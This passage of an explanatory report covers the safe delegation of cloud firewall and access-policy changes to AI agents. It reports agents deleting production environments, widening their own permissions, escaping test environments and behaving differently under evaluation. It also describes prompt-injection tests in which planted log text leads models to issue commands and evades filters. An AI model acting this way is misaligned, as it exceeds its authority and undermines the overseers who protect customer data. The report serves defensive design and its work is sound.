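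The database made recovery harder because it held both customers' chosen settings and the network's working state. Engineers had to work from database snapshots because they couldn't simply compare the two and correct the differences. An agent that deletes a security group could leave a team in a similar position, since stopping the agent or restoring its old code doesn't bring back the group, its rules or its attachments to machines.

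Cloudflare's tests had missed the fault because they followed the steps a customer would take, and none covered the job making changes by itself. The company had written the job as part of a programme to replace risky manual work with safer automation. It was also building a faster rollback system, but that wasn't ready. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls this gap unavoidable, since a known risk remains until the protection against it is finished. The risk does remain until then, but a team can postpone automated deletions until it can reverse them.

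### Snapstone

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the results of that programme, chiefly Snapstone, a system that bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it in stages. Software monitors the network's health during the release and automatically restores the earlier version if the measurements get worse. A package can hold a data file like the one from November or a setting like the one from December. Cloudflare had already released software this way, with each team choosing the measurements, stages and response to failure, but had let configuration changes skip the process.

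Cloudflare also changed how its software handles a configuration it can't read. Where possible, the software keeps the last version that worked. If there isn't one, each product either fails open, letting traffic through without the check, or fails closed, blocking it. Failing open is reasonable for a bot detector on a public website, where the alternative is an outage, but it would expose the orders if applied to the rule that protects the shop's database. Keeping the last working version can also expose them if that version contains the open port.

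The programme also dealt with lock-outs. In November and December, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept some staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 people in April 2026. Intruders could also use backup access, so it needs close monitoring.

Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented the November and December outages. This is plausible because the changes that caused those outages produced errors that software could measure within minutes. A rule that wrongly permits traffic might not produce such errors. Cloudflare doesn't make the same claim about the February outage, and it gives no figures for how many bad changes Snapstone has caught.

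### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have started to build rollback into agents' tools, but only 27 of the 435 works in one survey (about 6%) exposed any rollback mechanism.

*STRATUS* (2025) is a multi-agent system for keeping cloud services running. Bindschaedler describes it as an undo-and-retry approach based on "transactional no-regression", the idea that a failed repair shouldn't leave the system worse off. The agents can choose from a wide range of actions, but undoing them requires snapshots of the earlier state.

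Bindschaedler gives agents less freedom. They can propose only seven types of action, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or restoring a configuration, and a small trusted program checks each proposal before it runs. The program logs its progress so that after a crash it can finish or reverse what it started.

The tests ran on two sample applications on live test clusters, with agents based on GPT-4. Harm meant that response times or error rates got more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. With unrestricted command-line tools, the agents caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Limited to the seven actions, they caused none in 30 incidents, and none in another 50 on the same application when a further agent reviewed the plans. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as 12% and 7%. In a simulation of harder cases, the agents caused harm in 77% of incidents with unrestricted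 tools, 24% under the restrictions and 4% with the reviewing agent.

These results don't separate the value of rollback from the value of a short list of safe actions. The list contains no firewall rules or access policies, but an organisation could add them by specifying each action's class, how to undo it and which resources it locks. Like GuardedAct, the system would also need a test for exposure. Bindschaedler doesn't claim that the system protects against prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the data it reads for an instruction.

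*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call and handles recovery outside the agent's reasoning. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs a compensating action for each completed step. Developers can specify these actions, or a language model can choose them.

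The tests used simulated bookings and scheduling problems, not files or live cloud services. In the hardest test, an agent had to book three flights, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system left a clean result in two of three runs, compared with one of three for the best alternative. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model makes rollback reliable.

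The system assumes that a tool had no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it, which would be dangerous for security work. For example, it would treat the permanent deletion of a backup as harmless because no action can reverse it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption needs more work. Bindschaedler's default, which blocks actions that can't be undone, is better for security controls.

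*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of an agent's actions instead of trying to reverse them later. The agent's edits go into a separate copy of its files, and its messages and other outside actions wait in a queue. When the task is finished, software checks the whole series of steps and either applies the edits and releases the queue or discards both.

The researchers built 45 risky workflows, and an ordinary agent carried out the harmful effect in all of them. Defences modelled on existing products prevented the effect in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The workflows were designed around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle other risks. In separate rollback tests, Cordon restored local state in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue afterwards in all 15 checks.

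Those rollback results concern local files. Once Cordon has released an action to an outside service, it can record what happened and support a compensating action, but it can't restore the service from its copy. For the shop, Cordon could discard a bad edit to the Terraform file and hold back the command that applies it. After that command runs, the team needs AWS's own settings and some other form of rollback. While the command is held back, the agent can't learn whether the reporting job works under the new rules.

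| System | What the work concerns | Main limit for security changes |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Cloud services | Needs a snapshot of the earlier state |
| Bindschaedler's | Running services on test clusters | No firewall or access-policy actions |
| Perera and colleagues' | Simulated bookings and schedules | Treats a missing compensating action as no side effect |
| Cordon | Local files, with outside actions held in a queue | Can't recall an action after release |

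### Backups within the agent's reach

All these methods work only if the saved state survives the mistake. In April 2026, an agent deleted data at the company PocketOS, and it had access to the backups too. Backups that would protect against a disk failure don't protect against an agent that can delete them.

Terraform can rebuild the shop's database server, its security group and its rules from the infrastructure-as-code files, but the new database would be empty until the orders were restored from a backup. If the same role can delete both the database and its backups, one mistaken cleanup can erase the orders permanently.

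The team should keep a backup copy in a separate cloud account, where the agent's role has no permission to delete or overwrite anything. A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, as long as the agent can't shorten the delay. The copy's age also matters. If the shop backs up its database at 3 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., restoring the backup still loses 14 hours of orders.

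A backup job can also report success for months while it saves the wrong folder. The only convincing test is to restore the copy to an empty database, run the sales summary on it and compare the total with the original total.

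## The agent's own permissions and the untrusted data it reads

The agent that repaired the shop's database needed permission to propose firewall changes. Suppose the security team now wants it to tighten access policies by itself, starting with the reporting job's policy. The agent then needs permission to rewrite role policies. Because the agent also runs under a role, it can rewrite its own policy unless the team specifies which roles it may edit.

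### An account that can widen its own access

An agent that edits policies can expand its own permissions, whereas a reporting job with too many permissions keeps the same excess until somebody changes its policy. Even if the agent's policy allows only reading and writing role policies, one edit could add permission to delete every database in the account. A reviewer should therefore count everything the agent could grant itself as access it already has.

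An agent could add permissions to its own role without any bad intent. If AWS refuses a command, the agent may correctly work out that its role lacks a permission, and the obvious fix is to add it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gone beyond their authorised scope and reached other companies' production systems, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*.

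*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent that cannot read sensitive data may still have the authority to let someone else read it. The shop's agent never needs to see an order, but it could change the reporting job's policy so that the job writes its sales summaries to a public folder. A review that listed only what the agent can read would miss this risk.

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes one way to stop an agent from widening its limits. In the Dispach system, a single file holds an agent's settings, and the agent can edit many of them with a configuration tool. A fixed check in the tool protects six settings, including where the agent may write files and who may send it messages. The check blocks every change to five of the six, because software can't always determine whether a new value is narrower or wider than the old one.

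The check blocks the change even if the owner asks for it in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner's request from a stranger's. An owner who wants to widen the agent's scope has to edit the file directly. The protection covers only changes made with this tool, so an agent that can also run general commands could use them to edit the file.

### Limits the agent can't change

For the shop, the team could divide the work among four identities:

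| Identity | Who uses it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The agent, while it investigates | Read rules, policies and logs, but not passwords or orders |
| Proposer | The agent, when it has a draft | Open pull requests for the shop's Terraform files |
| Deployer | Deployment software, after approval | Apply the approved plan |
| Administrator | Two named people | Change the other three identities and their limits |

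Many organisations don't give their agents a separate identity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% used shared or generic accounts, and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. Some organisations did more than one of these. If the shop's agent used an engineer's account, the log would show that the engineer deleted a firewall rule, whether she or the agent did it. The team also couldn't shut off the agent's access without locking her out.

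An agent can also keep its access after its task ends. In a survey by Delinea, which sells access management, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access at the end of a session, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). A company that can revoke credentials at once may still need more time to end a running session.

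Short-lived credentials expire by themselves, which also limits the damage if they leak. Long-lived ones can end up in unexpected places. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of nine virtual machines that ran AI agents at a healthcare company, where the repairs included removing credentials from files that run whenever someone logs in. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a new credential for each operation. Cloud providers have begun to offer tools for managing agents' credentials. Help Net Security reports that Google, for example, has a managed vault for them and is previewing a way for agents to identify themselves to AWS and Azure without permanent keys.

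A short-lived credential gives little protection if its permissions are broad, since an agent can open a database to the internet in a second. The credential should therefore cover only the resource being changed. *OpenKedge* (2026) does this on AWS by giving the agent a temporary policy that names the exact resource in the approved change. An agent approved to edit the database's security group couldn't use that credential to edit the web server's.

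*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) keeps such credentials away from the agent. A trusted program issues a signed permission for one exact action. The agent presents it to a gateway, which checks that the request matches, marks the permission as used and makes the change with its own credentials. If the reply gets lost, the permission stays used, so the agent can't repeat a change that may already have happened.

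In one test, He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 permissions, about 80 for each, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. They ran this test on a single computer, and other tests used a mock target rather than a real cloud service. A gateway that enforces approvals still can't make a bad approval safe. When He and Yu gave the system a deliberately permissive policy, it authorised a harmful change.

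Read and write permissions belong in separate roles because an agent spends most of its time reading. It doesn't need permission to delete a rule while it searches the shop's logs. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that shows the model only the tools on the agent's list. The system also restricts the values an agent may use, for instance by limiting a role to three named data centres.

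The same design gives each agent a maximum set of permissions that no inherited role can exceed. On AWS, a permissions boundary can do this:

effective access = (role's policy ∩ boundary) \ explicit denies

If someone gives the agent's role full control of access policies by mistake, but the boundary permits only reading them, the agent can still only read. In some cases a resource's own policy can grant access that the boundary doesn't include, so the team should explicitly deny the most dangerous actions. This statement protects the agent's roles and the boundary itself:

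```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "iam:*",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/security-agent-*",
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-boundary"
  ]
}
```

The boundary leaves some gaps. An agent that may create roles could create one without the boundary and switch to it, so the team should either forbid the agent from creating roles or require the same boundary on every new role. The boundary also doesn't limit the roles the agent edits, so if the agent may rewrite the reporting job's policy, that job's role needs its own limit.

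The agent can also get around the boundary through infrastructure as code. If the Terraform files that define its role are in the same repository as the shop's other files, the agent can propose broader permissions for itself in a pull request. Once someone merges it, the deployment software makes the change under its own identity, so the deny above doesn't apply. The team should keep the files that define the agent's role in a separate repository that the agent can't write to.

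The last limit is to keep the agent from altering the record of its actions. The agent that carried out the audit in *Caging the Agents* could log in to all nine machines, but the company sent the record of its actions to a Google Cloud log that the agent could not edit or delete. The shop could send its AWS activity log to a separate account for the same reason. An agent's own log is a poor substitute for these records. According to the security company Sysdig, about seven processes are visible at the operating-system level for every action an agent writes in its log.

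### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the tool AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The incident became widely known on 20 February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with it.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that account. AWS engineers had allowed Amazon's coding tool Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it.

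Amazon published a rebuttal the same day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual work, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless its user changes the default.

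| Point | Financial Times' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Permissions | The tool had the same ones as its operator | The engineer had more than expected |
| Role of AI | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | A coincidence |
| Second outage | Involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | Did not affect AWS |

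TechTarget noted that Amazon's statement did not settle whether the deletion happened. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro replaced the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, but he gives no source. The dispute over the second outage is partly about where it happened. *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, from the news site GeekWire, reports that an AWS spokesperson told the site it took place elsewhere in Amazon.

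Nobody disputes that Cost Explorer went down, that someone had too much access, or that Amazon changed its rules afterwards. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and, according to The Decoder, also trained staff.

The two accounts disagree about whether to blame the role's configuration, as Amazon does, or the agent's choice to delete the environment, but both describe the same weakness. A tool that works with an engineer's permissions also gets any excess permissions in her role. If the agent had used a separate role that couldn't delete a production environment, its command would have failed.

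An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but excess permissions are probably more dangerous when an agent has them. People leave most of their permissions unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Over 30% of the time, six of the agents chose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would have been enough.

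Peer review would have given someone a chance to stop the deletion, but reviewers miss a lot. Kiro asks for approval by default, so an engineer may already have had that chance. It is unclear from the public accounts whether an engineer approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask.

An agent with no write access can still contribute to an outage. Quinn describes a second rebuttal from Amazon, in March 2026, about incidents on its shopping site. In one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documents.

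### Text that outsiders can write

Those documents were only old, but an attacker can also plant instructions where an agent will read them. A security agent is especially exposed to this kind of prompt injection because its job is to read records of strangers' activity.

| What the shop's agent reads | Who can put text in it |
|---|---|
| Web server log | Anyone who requests a page, because the log records the requested address and the browser's description of itself |
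| Login log | Anyone who types a username |
| Error reports | Any customer whose input causes an error |
| Support tickets | Customers and suppliers |
| Names and tags of cloud resources | Anyone who can create a resource, including an intruder with a stolen account |

A firewall or a log-search program treats untrusted input as data, but a language model receives it as text alongside its real instructions and has no reliable way to separate the two.

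Untrusted data can lead an agent to a wrong judgment even if the agent has no tools. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic attack logs and asked GPT-4o-mini to label them, summarise them or recommend a response. Across all their tests, the planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the best defence, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. A manipulated summary usually left out the attack or played it down, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all the successes.

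This was one small, older model, and newer ones may resist better. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April, with a wider range of results. Each model could read cloud logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran. Each model saw 32 records with planted commands, five times each.

When Shah told the models that they could investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet detected the planted text in 71.9% of trials, but in 19.4% it issued a different command that the test classed as dangerous.

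Telling the models to report findings without fixing anything reduced the rate at which they issued the planted command to below 2% for seven of the eight. Llama still issued it in 30% of trials. A read-only role would have blocked the command in every trial, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

Shah also tried filters meant to detect planted instructions. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 and Google's caught none, while Amazon's doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return. The filters detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log entry, so they had apparently been trained on attacks in a different setting. Shah wrote all the records himself, and real agents may have fewer tools than the ones he tested.

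Some models issued dangerous commands without an attacker. Llama did so in 44% of trials on ten ordinary records with nothing planted in them. Some of those records described incidents that engineers had already resolved and included the repair steps, which an agent could mistake for work still to be done.

### A closed list of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, combine a better filter with strict limits on what the agent can do. Their agent investigates security alerts from computers and proposes a response without writing any commands. It can only choose from six actions: block an internet address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the control software supplies.

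Suppose the agent decides to block an attacker's address. The change then goes through these steps:

1. The model returns the action "block IP" and the address.
2. The control software checks that the action is on the list.
3. It checks that the argument has the right form. An address must look like an address, so extra words or commands fail.
4. It inserts the address into a command that engineers wrote in advance for that operating system.
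5. It checks that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could start a second command.

The filter works separately and uses NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that screens a model's inputs and outputs, here through further calls to a language model. The researchers tested it with 200 adversarial inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, the 14-billion-parameter model detected 50 of the 200 adversarial inputs (25.0%). With it, the system detected 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is acceptable before a human review but too slow for checking logins.

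Eleven inputs still got through. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of passing, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 13 attempts, and sending text to a public web server takes almost no effort. In practice the attempts aren't independent, which may help the attacker. Ten of the 11 misses came from one public collection of test prompts, where the filter missed one in five. An attacker who finds a kind of text that passes can keep using it.

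The 94.5% figure may also overstate how well the filter would protect a cloud agent. Koutidis and colleagues took 150 of their inputs from public collections of requests a model should refuse, and wrapped them in log entries. Text that resembles a routine repair instruction, as many of Shah's records did, could be harder to recognise.

The harm a missed attack can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the shop's agent had a general command line and could edit access policies, one missed message could lead to almost any change in the account. If the agent were limited to a closed list of actions, the same message could at worst make it choose the wrong action or the wrong target. That limit applies to all 11 missed inputs and to new, untested kinds of attack.

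In a live test, the agent proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once, it proposed stopping a process but gave the wrong kind of identifier, which the argument check would have rejected. In the other four cases, the attack used a valid account, and the agent proposed blocking an address instead of disabling the user. Those four actions were on the list, but the attacker could have used the account again from another address. All 41 proposals waited for a person's approval and none ran, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would behave by itself.

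The argument check tests only the form of a request. It would accept "Block 10.1.1.10", which would cut off the shop's web server, and "Delete file", which could remove last month's sales summaries. The team would have to add a list of addresses and files that the agent may never act on, and keep requiring approval for deletions.

A closed list for the shop's firewall agent could be shorter. It might let the agent permit one named group to reach another on a listed port, remove a rule that isn't marked as protected, or refer the question to a person. Since "the whole internet" isn't a named group, no planted message could make the agent open the database to everyone.

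Some services do need rules that allow public access, and those could go to a reviewer. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) gives a similar, untested worked example in which an agent investigating a slow network proposes a new inbound rule. If the rule's source is 0.0.0.0/0, the design requires human review as well as automated checks.

Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of actions suits containing an attack better than repairing its cause, and that more complex repairs need a longer list or a person. Teams will be tempted to add a general action such as "run this command", which would remove most of the protection. The agent must also be unable to edit the list, because a planted message could otherwise make it add a missing action and then use it.

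## Who may delegate which controls, and under what rules

Someone must decide which actions go on the shop agent's closed list and who is accountable for the customers' orders if the list allows too much. The fullest official advice on such decisions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The advice is not legally binding, and it covers all kinds of agents.

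### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The guidance describes five kinds of risk. At the shop, they might look like this:

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or uses it for someone who has less | A developer who can't edit firewall rules gets the agent to do it for him |
| Design and configuration | The system around the agent is unsafe | Software checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so it keeps editing rules after the team has withdrawn them |
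| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | Told to keep the shop online, it puts off security updates that need a restart |
| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent misidentifies a client of the database, and the next writes a rule for it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents worked on a rule, and each log shows only one step |

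The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because it has write access to almost all of the file system. The agencies class this as a behavioural risk, but a narrower permission would have prevented the deletion however the agent behaved.

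The agencies want an agent to hold only the access its task needs, and never to change its own privileges. They say a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, such as a system reset, network egress (traffic leaving the network) or the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. They also want people to be able to reverse an agent's work afterwards.

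Most restrictive of all, organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

### Can control of a firewall be low-risk?

That sentence probably isn't meant literally, because the same guidance tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would be pointless if the whole job had to fall into one class. A literal reading would rule out most of the products that vendors now sell for this work, since a firewall usually protects something sensitive.

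Full control of a production firewall can't count as low-risk, since anyone who has it can expose the database with one command. Permission to make a single kind of change is sometimes low-risk. For example, closing port 5432 on a test database does little harm if the database holds fake orders and has no path to production, and if the agent has no permissions beyond that database. The last condition matters most, because an agent that could also edit production rules would have high-risk access even if its assigned task were low-risk.

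The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in a statement on 24 July. The statement was prompted by an incident in which models that OpenAI was testing, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency still wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to let autonomy increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature".

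The May and July documents both recommend increasing autonomy in steps and differ mainly in emphasis. The May guidance limits agents to low-risk work for now, while the July document treats that work as a starting point. Neither gives a test for when assurance has matured enough to expand autonomy.

A third document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, is more specific but harder to apply. It recommends requiring human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Every firewall edit changes a system's state, so the first rule seems to require a person to approve each one, while the second would let an agent make some edits on its own. The rules are compatible if a person can approve a whole class of edits in advance, but the document doesn't specify whether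 that counts as human approval.

### Does any rule require a human approver?

Older rules on change control also apply to changes that an agent makes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes control CM-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. CM-3 requires an organisation to determine which types of change it will control, review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with explicit regard to security and privacy, and keep a record. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* repeats the wording for cloud services that the US government buys. The accompanying discussion, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions boards of people that review and approve changes, but the control itself doesn't specify who approves them.

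Another control in the catalogue, AC-5, requires organisations to identify duties that different people must hold. An optional addition to CM-5 requires two qualified people to approve and carry out selected changes, but none of NIST's standard baselines includes it.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, would apply to the shop if it handles card data. According to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of version 4.0.1, every change to a network security control's configuration must be approved under the standard's change procedure. According to Tripwire's *Have you heard about new PCI 4.0 Section 1.2 spec*, that procedure starts with a description of the change and the reason for it. It also requires documented approval by "authorized parties", testing, and a way back to a secure state. Organisations must review these configurations at least every six months, according to Vanta's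 *What is the official requirement-by-requirement change log?* Staff access rights need approval by authorised "personnel", a word that, unlike "parties", does mean people.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, including security settings. Under a supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, whoever approves a change must be independent of whoever requests it or carries it out. Firms must also check the firewall rules of their most important systems every six months.

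NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential and important services, is looser. Regulation 2024/2690 sets out the details for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. They must document changes and, depending on the risk, test them and assess their impact before applying them. NIS2 also requires the people who manage a company to approve and oversee its security measures.

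None of these change-control provisions requires a person to approve each ordinary firewall change. A company could therefore argue that a manager who approves a narrow class of changes has approved every change in it, as IT departments have long done with routine changes. The argument is weak if the agent both writes a change and decides whether it belongs to the class, because then nobody independent checks the change before release. A company should discuss the argument with its auditor before relying on it.

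### Cybersecurity components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud providers and data centres. Under Recital 55, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify.

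An agent that only manages a data centre's firewalls is therefore normally outside this category. The word "solely" could matter if the same agent also controlled the cooling, because its maker couldn't rely on the exclusion for that part of its work. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles. A security product can also become high-risk by another route, for example if it evaluates employees' conduct.

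The exclusion reflects the Act's concern with physical safety. It is not evidence that a firewall agent is harmless, and it doesn't exempt a bank from DORA.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which are selections of existing controls with instructions for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* gives the position on 20 October 2026. Single agents and systems of several agents are both on the list of proposed uses, but the only overlay text on offer is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which dates from January. (The grand title follows an executive order of September 2026 that makes federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

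Work on agents' identities has gone further. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE (2026), was still asking how an organisation might identify its agents. In August, NIST wrote that an agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. In October, Booth et al. (2026) published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

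Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be more involved as the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

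Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, also warned against "consent exhaustion", or approval fatigue. An organisation that wants to delegate firewall work now has principles to follow but no official list that classifies firewall changes, so it has to write its own.

### A delegation table for the shop

The shop could sort changes by whether they widen or narrow access, how completely someone can undo them, their blast radius, and what software can check beforehand:

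| Change | Access | Way back | Blast radius | What software can check | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close port 5432 on a test database | Narrows | Exact | Test work | The target is on the test list | Acts alone, up to five times an hour |
| Block an attacker's address for an hour | Narrows | Exact and automatic | Customers who share the address | The address isn't protected | Acts alone and reports |
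| Isolate one of several web servers where malware is running | Narrows | Nearly exact | One server | The other servers are healthy | Acts alone and wakes the engineer on call |
| Close the open port on the orders database | Narrows | Exact, but it exposes the orders again | Orders and reports | Known clients keep their access | Prepares; the owner approves |
| Remove permissions from the reporting job | Narrows | Exact | One program, perhaps months later | Nobody gains access | Prepares; the owner approves |
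| Let a new program reach the database | Widens | The rule, but not copied data | The orders | Exactly who gains access | Prepares; the owner approves |
| Open a port to the whole internet | Widens | The rule, but not copied data | Everything behind the port | Exactly who gains access | Prepares; two people approve |
| Delete a backup or a log | No direct change | None | The orders, or the evidence | Very little | No permission |
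| Change the agent's own role or closed list | Can widen everything | Uncertain | The whole account | Very little | No permission |

To place a change that isn't in the table, the team can ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Is it impossible to undo, or does it touch logs, backups or the agent's own limits? The agent gets no permission for it.
2. Does it widen access to a production system? A person approves each change, and two people do if it admits the whole internet.
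3. Could it break something important without anyone noticing quickly? The owner approves each change.
4. Does it narrow access, affect little and have an exact way back? The owner may approve the whole class in advance.
5. None of these? A person decides.

One bad property therefore outweighs several good ones. For example, the agent may not add a rule by itself that opens the database to the internet, even though software can check exactly what the rule would do and can delete it in a second.

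As with approval requests, software rather than the agent should determine whether a change widens access. The class also mustn't depend on anything the agent can edit. If a tag marks a database as a test system and the agent can change tags, the agent can tag the orders database as a test system and so move it into the class where the agent acts alone.

Another organisation would set different limits. In a hospital, isolating an infected machine could interrupt a patient's treatment, so it might need a doctor's agreement as well as an engineer's.

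### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has closed production ports for months with the owner's approval, and nothing has gone wrong. The team now wants to let it act alone. If each change fails with probability p, and the changes are independent, the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

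p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the agent makes 20 such changes a month, its record supports these claims:

| Clean changes | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 month |
| 300 | 1% | 15 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12½ years |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 62½ years |

The first row shows how little a short trial can establish. A team that watches the agent for four weeks, as Microsoft suggests for its own product, may learn only that fewer than about one in seven changes fails. Even 300 changes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about ten failures a year at 1,000 changes a year.

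In practice the record usually proves less than the formula suggests, for several reasons:

- The changes may not be independent. If the 300 changes came in 30 batches of ten nearly identical edits, they are closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.
- Some failures go unnoticed. If the team detects only half of them, the bound for 300 changes doubles to 2%. The worst ones, such as an exposed database, may be the hardest to see.
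- Some failures come late. Removing a permission isn't clean until the year-end job has run without it.
- People may have corrected the agent's drafts. The record then describes the agent and its reviewer together, and the reviewer is exactly what the team wants to remove. Every correction should count as a failure.

A new model weakens the inference further, because the old record comes from a different system. New instructions or tools also weaken it, but less. The team can rerun the 300 old requests with the new model in a copy of the environment, which might take an afternoon instead of 15 months. This should reveal a plainly worse model, but it covers only situations that have already come up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

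Rare, severe failures are a more serious problem because they may not show up in the agent's record. Suppose one change in 5,000 exposes the orders, at a cost of $500,000. That averages $100 per change, yet the team would have a 94% chance of seeing no exposures in 300 changes. Ruling out a failure this rare would take the 15,000 clean changes in the table's last row.

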